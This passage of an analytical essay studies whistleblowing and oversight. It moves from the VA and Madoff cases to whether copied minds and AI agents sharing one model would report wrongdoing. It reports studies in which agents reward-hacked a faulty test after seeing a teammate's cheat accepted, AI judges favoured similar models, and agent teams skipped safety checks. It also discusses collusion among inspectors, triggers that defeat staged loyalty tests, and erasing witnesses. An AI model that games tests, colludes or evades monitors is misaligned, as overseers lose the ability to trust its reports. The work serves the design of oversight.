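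The allegation about deaths was much harder to judge. The whistleblower never gave investigators 40 names. Investigators found 40 patients who had died while on the official list, but the wait had not necessarily caused their deaths. Some patients were already seeing specialists, and others had care outside the VA. The doctors identified 28 patients whose care had suffered clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They also found 17 cases of poor care unrelated to delay, and 14 of those patients had died. The office wrote that it was "unable to conclusively assert" that the lack of timely, good care had caused the deaths.

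Readers disputed this sentence and whether the office had been independent when it wrote it. The office defended itself in *Response to Baseless Allegations Regarding the 'Phoenix Report'* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2014). The sentence was also easy to misread. *Delays Didn't Necessarily Cause Veteran Deaths, VA Report Finds* (Good, Marshall and Dooley, 2014) had a careful headline but went on to tell readers that the delays and cover-ups had caused no deaths, which does not follow. To show that delay killed a patient, a doctor must show that the patient would probably have lived with prompt treatment, and medical records often can't settle this. The office applied a demanding standard to the question that interested the public most, and many people took a failure to prove harm as proof that there was none.

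Congress could have acted much earlier, since the warnings about waiting times were public. The inspector general had described scheduling problems, long waits or poor care in 18 reports since 2005 (Casey 2014, *Inspector General Finds Problems at US Department of Veterans Affairs' Medical Facilities*). None attracted nearly as much attention as the one on Phoenix. The VA's regional director had also found in 2012 and 2013 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules, and in May 2013 a senior official excused hospital directors from certifying compliance with them that year. Congress and VA officials understood the warnings well enough but lacked a reason to act. The allegation of 40 deaths gave them one, although it was the part of the complaint with the weakest evidence.

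The publicity also led other witnesses to come forward. After the story reached the national news, the office received roughly 225 allegations about Phoenix and roughly 445 about manipulated waiting times elsewhere, and it opened investigations at 93 sites. Some employees had probably known for years but spoke up only when they thought somebody would listen.

### Asking for records and comparing reports

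Someone who receives a tip but cannot follow its argument can still ask which records would look different if the tip were true, and who besides the accused holds them. Instead of working through Markopolos's pages of calculations, the SEC could have asked DTC whether Madoff's firm held the shares it claimed to hold. Foote's complaint led to a question that a clerk could answer by checking whether the patients on the printouts were also on the official list.

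Suppose the inexpert screener asks for such a record for each of the 306 forwarded tips, and the record supports the informant in 80 percent of the real cases and, by error or coincidence, in 5 percent of the others. About 24 tips remain, of which roughly 10, or 40 percent, are real. That is a higher share than the expert achieved, although the expert would still have found eight more real wrongs. The method works only if the receiver decides beforehand which reply would contradict the accused and then acts on it, which the SEC twice failed to do. It fails completely if the accused controls the only records or if the wrong leaves no record.

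Receivers can also compare reports from people who don't know one another. If a real wrong produces a second, independent complaint 30 percent of the time and a false alarm does so 2 percent of the time, the second complaint multiplies the odds that the wrong is real by 15. That is almost as informative as the expert's opinion, and noticing it depends more on good filing than on knowledge of finance. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was really trading options in the volumes he claimed. In April 2004 SEC examiners found e-mails in which employees of another firm showed, step by step, that he could not be trading those volumes. Markopolos had been making a similar case since 2000. The SEC had all three warnings, but no one seems to have weighed them together.

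The factor of 15 applies only if the reports are independent. Suh thought that Markopolos's report overlapped with a magazine article that had prompted the earlier examination. Ten complaints from people who have read the same article may be worth little more than one, and the same might be true of ten complaints from copies of one mind, even without a shared source. A receiver should therefore also ask informants how they know, because two people who reach the same conclusion from different records provide much stronger evidence than two who repeat the same rumor.

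### Two informants who want different things

Informants usually want something, and an overseer who can't check their claims can still make use of that motive. The SEC questioned Madoff at length and refused further evidence from Markopolos. If its staff had been able to show Markopolos Madoff's answers, Markopolos would have had strong reason to point out the contradictions. Economists have worked out when letting one party challenge another's account in this way should reveal the truth.

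*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker advised by informants who know the facts perfectly but want a different response than the decision maker does. The informants face no penalty for lying, and nobody can verify what they say. Suppose a problem's seriousness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The overseer wants a response that matches the seriousness, and an employee wants one 0.1 higher.

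If the overseer believed whatever number the employee gave, the employee would always add 0.1. With one informant, the overseer can learn at most whether the problem is "minor" (below 0.3) or "major" (above 0.3), with no finer detail. The overseer responds to "minor" with 0.15 and to "major" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. At exactly 0.3, the employee would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the employee has no reason to lie on either side of 0.3.

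Krishna and Morgan then add a second informant, who speaks after hearing the first. If both want too strong a response, the overseer gains nothing by consulting both instead of only the less biased one. Consulting both always helps when one wants too strong a response and the other wants too weak a one.

To see why, suppose a manager who wants a response 0.1 too low can answer the employee. The true seriousness is 0.5, and the employee claims 0.6. The overseer ignores any answer between 0.4 and 0.6, because the manager would like the overseer to believe such a figure even if 0.6 were true. An answer of 0.35 is more believable, because if 0.6 were true, the manager would want a response of 0.5, and 0.35 is further from 0.5 than 0.6 is. Since the truth is 0.5, the manager wants 0.4 and prefers 0.35 to 0.6, so he answers 0.35. The employee then gets a response of 0.35 and would have done better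 to tell the truth. If the employee says 0.5, the manager has no believable answer that he prefers, so he lets the claim stand.

This threat keeps the employee honest even if the overseer knows nothing about the subject. It fails at the bottom of the scale, where the manager cannot give a lower number. Krishna and Morgan prove that the overseer can never learn everything if each informant speaks only once, but may learn everything in a longer debate that allows a rebuttal.

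The assumptions are strict, because both informants must know the truth and the overseer must know the direction and size of each one's bias. In the example, a manager who actually wanted a response 0.3 too low could answer an honest report of 0.5 with 0.25, and the overseer would believe him. SEC staff would have had trouble estimating Markopolos's bias, and even more trouble estimating Madoff's. Opposed informants are most useful to an overseer who understands people's interests better than their work, as many legislators may.

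### Paying people to argue opposite sides

Someone may still have to find the evidence before anyone can argue about it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask whether an overseer should hire one neutral investigator or two advocates for opposite sides. They assume the overseer cannot see how hard anyone searched and can base pay only on the decision that follows.

Suppose a legislature may expand a program, cut it or leave it alone. A search for evidence in favor of expansion costs $1,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time, as does a separate search for evidence in favor of cuts. If only one search succeeds, the legislature makes the change that evidence supports. Otherwise, it leaves the program alone. A neutral investigator gets a bonus when the evidence leads to a change.

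An investigator who searches one side has a 40 percent chance of a bonus. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 48 percent, because what the second search finds sometimes cancels what the first found. The bonus must therefore be at least $12,500 for the extra 8 percentage points to cover the $1,000 cost of the second search, and the legislature will pay $6,000 on average. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade the investigator to search both sides, because a second search would never improve the chance of earning it.

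An advocate gets paid only if the decision is in his favor. With two advocates searching, each wins 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make each search worthwhile. The legislature pays about $2,000 on average, a third of what the neutral investigator costs, for the same evidence. Advocates are cheaper because neither has to risk undermining his own case.

Advocates hide evidence that hurts their case. The model allows for some of this because the opponent is looking for that evidence, but its conclusions depend on nobody being able to forge evidence and on the legislature understanding the evidence it sees. An overseer without expertise may not understand it. If two engineers argue about a weld in front of a committee of lawyers, the lawyers may have nothing to go on except which engineer sounded more confident. An opponent helps most when he can reduce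 the dispute to something outsiders can check, such as a missing test or a record that contradicts a statement.

Collusion does more damage, and both models exclude it. In the example, the bonuses just cover each advocate's costs when both search, so neither makes a profit. If they secretly agree that only one will search, that one wins 40 percent of the time and collects about $1,670 on average. The search costs $1,000, so they can split about $670. The legislature hears evidence from one side and nothing from the other, and concludes that the other side had nothing to find. In 40 percent of these cases, a search would have found evidence against the change.

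The employee and the manager in the other example could make a similar deal. The manager might let an exaggerated complaint pass this month if the employee keeps quiet about a real one next month. The overseer would then be trusting reports that nobody had challenged, and the lack of an objection from the other side would no longer be a sign of honesty. Such bargains are easiest between people who will deal with each other for years and can return favors out of the overseer's sight, as colleagues in one agency usually can.

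## Whether officials copied from the same mind would report one another

Colleagues who agree to hide something usually have to talk about it first, and an inspector may later find their e-mails. Officials copied from one person might not need to talk, because each copy could decide on its own that some misconduct is not worth reporting. All of them would then stay silent, with no messages for an inspector to find. Nobody can test this yet, so the arguments rest on theory and on comparisons with people and AI systems.

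### Shulman's argument for uniform staff

Shulman's paper is about superorganisms, by which he means groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His plan is to staff a government with loyal copies and replace them before their values can drift. This works only if the copies accept deletion, and most people would presumably object to being deleted.

Shulman answers that some people would not. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way may regard being deleted and restarted from last night's saved state as no worse than forgetting an evening. However, the survey asked about a person's own future, not about fellow copies who continue to work alongside them. Shulman also expects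 some people to accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. An employer could strengthen that attitude by trying different kinds of training on many copies and keeping what worked.

He thinks competition would favor such workers. An employer who restarts a worker from its most alert moment for every short task might get several times as much work from the same computers, so emulations that refuse deletion would lose their jobs to those that accept it. Uniform and devoted staff might then become common even if no government tried to create them.

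If Shulman is right, whoever chooses which mind to copy largely decides whether any official will report another. A leader who wants silence could stage a scene in which a superior breaks the law, see whether a copy reports it, delete that copy, and test a fresh one with a different crime. A human applicant would remember the first test and become suspicious, but a fresh copy would have no memory of earlier tests.

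Frequent replacement would also destroy testimony. A scheduler at the Phoenix veterans' hospital could remember years of false waiting times, but a copy that starts each morning from the same saved state would know about only one day of them. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what the work requires, so the employer would decide which memories survive. Replacement would help the overseer in one way, because a copy due for deletion the same day has no career to protect. In the inequality for the engineer's choice, the retaliation term, C, would be close to zero for such a copy, unless the employer threatened somebody else.

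### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Teams and firms share values to a considerable degree, but nations do so much less, even though it would help them greatly in war. Hanson takes this as a sign that sharing values gets harder as groups grow. He suspects Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that an employer could hold fixed while the rest of the mind learns. If values are instead mixed up with everything else a mind knows, copies that adapt to different circumstances will come to want different things, and finding and removing the differences may be difficult.

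The problem is worse when copies do different jobs. Suppose one copy spends a year auditing hospitals and another spends it negotiating with contractors. There may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Their employer can restart both from a common state and lose a year of skill, or keep both trained versions and accept that they have diverged. The single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that an employer could make people much more loyal without drawbacks, since evolution and culture have long shaped humans to fit into loyal teams. Increasing loyalty further might make minds less agile.

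His other objection is that copies with identical values can still coordinate poorly. Two copies may both want to protect their agency but disagree about whether to hide a mistake or confess it, because they have seen different evidence about how likely it is to be discovered.

Hanson's view is more hopeful for an overseer. Copies that have adapted to different work notice different things and have different interests, as ordinary colleagues do, so one may report what another has done. But Hanson was mainly arguing that copies would not merge into a single power ruling a whole civilization. In a note added to the post, he accepts that all the workers doing one range of tasks may be copies of the same intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. An office that keeps waiting lists or prepares surveillance applications handles about one such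 range of tasks. So Hanson could be right about civilizations even if the fifty officials who see a particular wrong are close copies of one another.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that emulated firms and cities would watch for nepotism among copies of the same person and avoid relying too heavily on any one group of copies. He compares this with how industrial economies weakened family clans, whose members favored relatives over better-qualified strangers. The risk of nepotism gives an organization that wants good work a reason to hire from several templates, but it matters much less to a leader who would accept worse work in return for silence.

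### How much silence correlation can produce

Suppose fifty officials see the same wrong and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92.

A common argument against conspiracy theories uses the same reasoning. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* assumes that each of N conspirators has a small chance p of exposing the secret in a given period, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimates that a scientific cover-up with a few thousand participants would fail within decades, and one with hundreds of thousands in less than five years. These estimates assume that participants leak independently of one another.

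If the fifty officials are identical copies in identical circumstances, either all of them report a wrong or none does, and the chance of any report is only 5 percent. The expected number of reports per wrong is 2.5, the same as for fifty independent people. Independent people's reports would be spread across most wrongs, but the copies would send an overseer fifty reports on one wrong in twenty and none on the other nineteen.

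A 5 percent chance of reporting might mean that the copied official would report one wrong in twenty, depending on the details of each case. It might instead mean that one candidate in twenty is the kind of person who reports. That would be worse, because a government that had copied one of the other nineteen would never hear about any wrong, however many its officials witnessed.

Real copies would fall between identical and independent, since even copies of the same age hold different posts. A beta-binomial model describes such cases by assuming that each group of officials has its own reporting rate, averaging 5 percent across groups, and that members of a group decide independently at that rate. The more the rate varies between groups, the more alike the members of one group are. A correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for independent officials to 1 for identical ones.

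With a correlation of 0.5, the first official has a 5 percent chance of reporting. If the first stays silent, this is a sign that the group's rate is low, and the second official's chance is only 2.5 percent. If both stay silent, the third's chance is 1.7 percent, and by the fiftieth it is 0.1 percent. The chance that nobody reports is therefore

(1 − 0.05/1) × (1 − 0.05/2) × … × (1 − 0.05/50) ≈ 0.80,

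which leaves about a 20 percent chance of at least one report. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation between officials | Chance that at least one of fifty reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 92% |
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% |

Most of the loss occurs at low correlations, since a correlation of only 0.1 removes more than a third of the chance of a report. Human colleagues are not independent either, because they have had the same training, read the same memos and fear the same boss. A human office may well have a correlation of 0.1 or 0.25, so copying might reduce the chance of a report from something like 40 or 60 percent to 20 percent or less, rather than from 92 percent to 5 percent.

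Hiring more copies raises the chance of a report only slightly. At a correlation of 0.5, five thousand copies would have a 37 percent chance of producing a report. Fifty independent people would have a 92 percent chance, and matching that would take about 10^22 copies.

Adding new templates helps much more. If the officials come from five unrelated templates and the copies of each are identical, the chance of a report is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23 percent, whether each template has ten copies or ten thousand. If the ten copies of each template have also diverged, with a correlation of 0.5 among them, the chance rises to about 52 percent. So the divergence that Hanson expects would help an overseer considerably, particularly in an office that already uses several templates.

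Even if every copy wanted to keep a secret, the risk of accidental exposure would still increase with the number of copies. The conspiracy model includes accidents as well as deliberate leaks, and accidents such as sending a file to the wrong address depend on each copy's own circumstances. Fifty copies might share a tendency to be careless, but they would not all make the same mistake on the same day.

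### Screening for loyalty, and its opposite

Copying also makes loyalty tests more effective, because the leader has to screen only one person correctly. Suppose 5 percent of candidates would certainly report a wrong and the others never would, and a leader's test detects 90 percent of the reporters and rejects no one else. About 0.5 percent of the people who pass are reporters whom the test missed. If the leader hires fifty different people who passed, the chance that at least one is a reporter is about 23 percent, but if the leader hires one person who passed and makes fifty copies, the chance is about 0.5 percent.

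By the same arithmetic, a uniform staff can also protect an overseer. A scheme might need five accomplices in an office of fifty, where each official has a 20 percent chance of being willing to join. If the officials are fifty different people, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least five are willing, and a manager who knows the staff can recruit those five and keep the others away. If all fifty are identical copies of one person, the chance that the manager can find any accomplices falls to 20 percent, and it is close to zero if tests have shown that this person reports such schemes. Diversity makes it easier to find both whistleblowers and accomplices. A uniform staff is therefore most dangerous when many officials see a wrong and one report would expose it, and safest when the wrong needs several accomplices.

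Shulman's uniform bureaucracy could uphold a liberal constitution because copies of someone who would refuse an illegal order would all refuse it. Each copy could also expect the others to refuse, so none would fear being the only one. A human official considering whether to report can never be so sure of support.

The protection depends on who holds the saved state of the template. A manager with access to it could try a thousand cover stories on a thousand copies, delete those copies, and then tell the working staff the one story that no copy had questioned. The manager could also divide the scheme into parts so small that no copy would see a crime to report, even though each would still be as honest as the tests had shown.

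### Blind spots

Copies could stay silent because none of them notices the wrongdoing, because all of them approve of it, or because they are loyal to someone whom a report would harm. Any of these causes could produce the correlations in the table, but an overseer would face a different problem in each case.

A blind spot can make a copy miss wrongdoing without hiding anything. The SEC attorney who handled Markopolos's complaint found Madoff's trade confirmations reassuring, and fifty copies of her made that week would probably have found them reassuring too. Questioning the copies would not have helped, since they would have answered honestly that the trades seemed real. Later experience could correct some blind spots, and copies who went on to different work might lose them at different times. Blind spots that come from a person's temperament or way of reasoning would probably last.

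The copies' agreement could also mislead people, because it would look like a series of independent checks. Errors in the FBI's surveillance applications got past different people in several posts. If copies of one mind had filled all of those posts, their signatures would have been even weaker evidence that the applications were accurate.

### Approval

Officials may also see an act clearly and think it right. *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 925 American police officers by telephone. About a quarter agreed that it is sometimes acceptable to use more force than the law allows against someone who attacks an officer. A squad of fifty different officers would, on average, include about 12 who hold this view and 38 who reject it. If a city instead copied one officer chosen at random, there would be about a one-in-four chance that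 the whole force held it.

Officers' views of what is wrong also affect what they say they would report. In *Whistleblowing Decisions by Police Officers*, Tankebe and Fulzele (2024) surveyed 975 officers in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. The officers said they would be more likely to report a colleague for planting evidence than for using violence against a suspect. Tankebe and Fulzele also describe an earlier survey of 208 officers in Ghana, in which those who considered an act wrong were more likely to report a colleague for it.

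Approval might be the easiest cause of silence to discover, because someone who thinks an act is right has less reason to deny approving of it when asked. It would be harder to discover if the copies knew that their overseer disagreed. Shulman's tests would help, since a government could describe many possible abuses to one copy and learn the views of the whole staff. But a leader who approves of the same abuses would count the copy's approval in the template's favor.

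### Loyalty

Officials who know that an act is wrong may still protect the person who did it. In the American survey, more than 80 percent of officers rejected the idea that a "code of silence" is essential to the trust that good policing needs. Yet 52 percent agreed that officers commonly ignore a colleague's misconduct, and 61 percent disagreed that police always report serious crimes involving abuse of authority. Two-thirds expected an officer who reported a colleague to get the cold shoulder. The survey is more than 25 years old, and it asked officers about their colleagues, whose behavior they may have misjudged. Still, if most officers meant what they said, officers often stay silent about misconduct even though most of them disapprove of doing so.

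The danger of police work encourages this kind of loyalty. Police Chief Magazine's *How to Encourage Reporting of Professional Misconduct* explains that officers on the front line depend on their colleagues for safety, so disloyalty seems especially serious. Favors also strengthen loyalty, because an officer whose own violation goes unreported comes to feel a duty not to report anyone else, as Tankebe and Fulzele describe. An official inquiry into police corruption in New South Wales found that officers had known about their colleagues' misconduct and relied on "the blind hope that no one would break" the code.

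Fear also keeps police officers silent. Police Professional's *PFEW survey exposes 'deep gaps' in misconduct handling* reports that 42 percent of officers surveyed by the Police Federation of England and Wales rated support for people who report misconduct or testify about it as poor, while 12 percent rated it as good. It is therefore hard to say how much of the silence comes from affection for colleagues and how much from fear of them.

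Officers also learn some of this loyalty at work. Schuck and Rabe-Hemp (2022), in *Breaking the Code of Silence*, followed 654 American recruits through training academies and found that their experiences there strengthened their adherence to the code. If emulated officials resembled these recruits, it would matter when their minds were copied. Copies made before the training might lack the code, while copies made after years of service would start with the habit of silence. Restarting the early copies often could keep them from learning the code, but it would also erase their memories of any misconduct they had witnessed.

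Loyalty among copies could be stronger or weaker than loyalty among police officers. Shulman's superorganisms are loyal by definition, since their members will die for one another's aims. But he also notes that a person might care about future versions of herself without caring about copies made alongside her. A copy might see another copy as itself, a close relative, or a rival for promotion. People already differ in how they would regard their copies, and an employer could choose whom to copy on that basis.

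If copies do care about one another, an employer could pressure them by threatening to stop using their template altogether, a kind of threat that hardly works on human beings. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example has 999 copies and cares about each of them only 1 percent as much as about herself. The threatened loss would matter to her about eleven times as much as losing her own job. Even a copy that expects to be deleted tonight, and so may not fear for itself, could stay silent to protect the others.

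Loyalty to a leader would be a greater problem than loyalty to fellow copies. A copy that protects its siblings might still report a minister from a different template, while one chosen for devotion to the minister would not report him but might readily report a sibling who had betrayed him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) similarly argues that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants who could refuse an order, and that an AI workforce built to be loyal to one person would remove that check. The report also suggests that a small group could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. This argument applies less well to emulations than to purpose-built AI, because an employer would have to find a person with the right loyalties instead of designing one, and people sometimes change their minds about leaders they have served.

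A leader would also have to detect candidates who only say the right things. Tankebe and Fulzele cite evidence that police officers' stated willingness to report does not correlate with whether they say they have ever done it. If emulations were similar, a leader or an overseer would learn very little from interviews and would have to rely on staged situations.

### AI agents that share one model

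AI systems are the only copied minds that anyone can study at present, since a company can run thousands of copies of the same model. They are an imperfect analogy because, unlike emulations, they do not inherit a particular person's memories, friendships and fears, but they offer some evidence on shared blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models judging one another's answers favored models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71 percent correct and another company's model as 67 percent correct, although the other company's model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 to 41 percent. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Choosing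 officials from different templates might therefore bring less variety than the number of templates suggests if all the templates had excelled at the same examinations. The models studied are much weaker than current ones, and the study shows a correlation without establishing its cause.

Experiments with teams of agents suggest that copies of one model behave differently in different settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone, and 94 percent of the time after they saw the system accept a teammate's cheat. Warnings from teammates also influenced agents. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, compared with 12 after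 one warning and 2 after two, though a warning did much less once the system had accepted the cheat. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked teams of nine agents, all running the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's, although on a different task the same model's safety score fell by only 3 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or repair the harm they found, and the most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and circulate a written safety specification. Sharing a model therefore did not make each agent act as though the whole result depended on it. One model in Vaid's study behaved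 more like officials copied from a mind known to report. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

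## Designing inspectors and reporting channels for emulated officials

Even an official who always reports wrongdoing, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiment, helps an overseer only if the report reaches the overseer and the official can still explain it. An employer that runs its officials as software could not only dismiss a whistleblower but also erase its memory of what it saw, which no employer can do to a human.

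The published proposals for organizing emulations deal with arms treaties, very long-lived institutions and the control of AI, not with whistleblowers. Applying them to a reporting channel takes inference, as does most of this comparison:

| Part of a human channel | How an employer could defeat it with emulated staff | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who remembers | Restore a copy saved before she saw the wrong | A sealed copy of the witness, saved when she reports |
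| Protection from dismissal | Delete, pause or slow her | Outside control of the hardware she runs on |
| Records an inspector can demand | Edit the only log | Logs that several bodies hold at once |
| A confidential hotline | Read her messages, or her thoughts | A line that the employer does not run |
| An independent inspector | Appoint a copy of the people under inspection | Inspectors from other templates |

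### Deletion, rollback and slowing

A manager could delete an emulated whistleblower, which destroys her testimony, or pause her, which delays it for as long as he likes. Rollback, which means restoring her from an earlier saved state, would probably suit him best because she can keep doing her job. If that state was saved before she saw the wrongdoing, the restored official has the same name and skills but no memory of it, and she will sincerely tell an investigator that she saw nothing wrong.

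Frequent backups would make rollback very precise. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes (five minutes as the emulation experiences them). If an official discovered something, a manager who held those copies could restore her from one saved just before the discovery, erasing little else. She might notice that her clock had jumped, but the manager may control the clock too.

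Slowing an official down is easier to excuse, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, according to the same book, and a manager could claim to be saving money. At a thousandth of human speed, a troublesome official would need about six weeks to do an hour's writing. Officials who run fast would instead face long waits for a response. US law allows 21 days for a credible intelligence complaint to reach Congress, which an official running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as more than 57 years.

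Cheap retaliation also weakens the remedy that Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose, which relies partly on investigations that no complaint prompted. In the earlier example, punishing an employee cost the manager 150. If a rollback costs him only 5, then even under the policy that kept him honest before, wrongdoing with a threat earns him

100 − (200 + 5) × 0.4 = 18.

To deter the manager, the inspector would have to investigate about 49 percent of the managers nobody had complained about. The manager also has less need to work out who complained, since he can roll back the whole office. The threat of a rollback won't deter an official who doesn't mind being rolled back, but carrying it out still silences her.

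### Who holds the hardware, backups and logs

When Trump dismissed the 17 inspectors general, their agencies cut off their access to devices and buildings. An agency that ran an emulated inspector on its own servers could switch the inspector off. A law against removal would protect an emulated inspector only if someone outside the agency controlled the servers.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes this dependence using a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, which is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees. It decreases when there are more independent suppliers or when a supplier has less discretion.

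Chomanski quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who has proposed encryption, tamper-resistant machines, and giving emulations ownership or legal protection of their hardware, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies." Chomanski objects that these protections would have to be enforced by ordinary people, who might abuse their power just as the emulations' creators might. He would rather let emulations buy protection from competing firms, or choose among countries that want them as taxpayers, so that they can leave a protector that fails them.

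Competition seems unlikely to help officials much. An official whom the state restores every morning may have no income to spend on protection, and few governments would let someone who knows the treasury's passwords move to a foreign server. But a government could divide control among several bodies. Suppose a ministry, an audit office and a court each hold part of a digital key, and any two parts are enough to pause, delete, slow or restore an official. A minister who wants to roll back a witness already controls the ministry's part and needs one more. If the audit office and the court would each independently give in to him 20 percent of the time, he succeeds 36 percent of the time. Requiring all three parts lowers that to 4 percent, but it also lets any one body block a legitimate repair.

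These figures depend on the custodians being independent. If one president can dismiss the heads of both outside bodies, they may give in together, and the 4 percent could rise to as much as 20 percent.

Logs are easier to protect, because each body can keep its own copy. A custodian can also publish a digital fingerprint of the log every hour, a short number that would no longer match if anyone changed the log afterwards. A mismatch would prove that someone had changed the log, but it would not recover the original. Fingerprints also don't help if the minister gives his order where nothing records it.

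If a manager secretly rolls an emulated official back to an earlier state, she won't know that she has anything to complain about, so someone else may have to act for her. Chomanski suggests a similar arrangement for emulated animals, which cannot hire a protector. He proposes letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animals and keep part of the damages, much as a qui tam whistleblower does. He admits that this would give prospective plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse.

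### Joint inspection teams

Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other. Each runs its government with copies from a different lineage, meaning the copies that descend from one template, and both want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology. Neither would trust the other's inspectors, so he proposes joint teams that work as follows:

1. Each team includes copies from both lineages.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and every member can check the incoming data.
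3. The team observes and tests everyone whom the treaty covers.
4. Each member has a separate way to alert the outside world.
5. Messages are public, and short enough to leave little room for codes.
6. The inspectors regularly return to a saved state, so each side can admit them without fear that they will use its secrets against it.

A legislature could adapt this to its own government by pairing copies of the minister's preferred template with copies of one he did not choose. Any one inspector could raise the alarm, so the minister's loyalists could not defeat the inspection by staying silent. This would also produce more false alarms. If ten inspectors each raised one every thousand days, the legislature would hear one about every hundred days, which it could probably tolerate.

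The resets are harder to adapt. A treaty inspector who finds a secret weapons laboratory can report it the same day, but the FBI's problems with its surveillance applications became clear only when auditors compared 29 of them. Inspectors who forgot each file overnight could not have made that comparison. They could leave notes for their successors, but these might contain the secrets that the reset was meant to erase, and anyone who edited the notes would control what the next team knew. One possible compromise is to forbid resets while an inquiry is open.

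Using different templates does not rule out collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that AI agents who are each well aligned can start to collude as they interact, in ways that auditing any single agent would miss. It recommends monitoring and sanctioning the group as a whole. Resets would help, because an inspector who will forget today's favor by tomorrow cannot return it. However, a bargain that two templates struck before anyone saved their states would survive every reset. Short messages would not prevent collusion either, since ten yes-or-no answers can convey 1,024 prearranged meanings. A legislature could make such bargains harder by drawing each team at random from a large pool of templates.

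Shulman's inspection teams protect the ruling lineages from each other. If both governments want to ignore an abuse or find disloyal citizens, the same teams can help them.

### Staged wrongs

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, asks how an institution could stay faithful to its goals for millions of years. It is mainly about newly designed AI systems, but much of it could apply to emulations. One proposal is to test a subject in a simulated situation where it sees suspicious behavior that it ought to report. The testers are at least as capable as the subject, and may be copies of it, so they should be able to find and remove any clue that the situation is a test.

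A staged crime can test an emulated official even if she suspects it is staged, as long as she cannot be sure. If 99 of every 100 apparent crimes are staged, an official who sees one should think there is a 1 percent chance that it is real. She then has more reason to report it, because staying silent would probably mean failing a test, and a fictitious criminal will not retaliate. But she may also carry out a real unlawful order because she assumes that no real money will move. The testers should therefore check whether she refuses the order as well as whether she reports it.

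Forethought describes two kinds of situation that testers cannot easily stage. Some events unfold over a long time, which makes them expensive to simulate. Some inputs are easy to recognize but very hard to produce, such as the factors of a huge number. A subject could behave well in every test and badly only when it met such an input. A corrupt minister might exploit this by signing his unlawful orders with a secret digital key. His accomplices would obey orders that carried his signature and report any other unlawful orders, so they would appear to be reliable whistleblowers in tests.

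Forethought suggests supervising subjects more closely when they face situations that no test could have covered, and using tools that read their internal workings. Such tools might reveal that a subject was trying to work out whether it was being tested, or make it believe that it was not. A ministry with the same tools might detect an official's intention to report before she acted on it, and restore her to an earlier state. The value of staged tests also depends on what the testers consider wrongdoing. A dictator could stage a scene in which a colleague criticizes him, and delete every official who fails to report it.

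### Asking a copy who knows less

What officials learn on the job may change their values. Forethought proposes to check for this with copies that have not had the same experiences. Before an important decision, the institution would start up many copies of the original mind and give each a different summary of the situation, with the evidence in a different order. The copies would discuss which summaries were fair and compare their conclusions. If the conclusions depended on the order of the evidence, something other than the facts would be influencing them. Copies that had spent much less time on a subject would also supervise a copy doing long research on it, and would have to approve each new idea.

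Running earlier copies of an emulated official could be a good way to check an accusation she makes. Say she has spent a year on procurement accounts and now alleges fraud, and her manager says that she has a grudge. An inspector could start up ten copies of her saved before she took the job and give them the accounts. If nine of them find the fraud too, the grudge is a poor explanation. The copies might share a blind spot, so the inspector should also give the accounts to copies of someone else.

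The method can also count against a truthful whistleblower. A copy that reads a summary may reject a sound accusation because it lacks the year of experience that makes the evidence convincing, much as the SEC's staff failed to see how strong Markopolos's calculations were. Forethought treats strong disagreement from a less-informed copy as a possible sign that the better-informed one has gone wrong. If the disagreement persists, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its staff away from the information that caused it, which would be a cover-up if the information were that the government tortures prisoners. Forethought acknowledges that its methods could suppress changes of mind that come from learning and reflection, as well as unwanted ones.

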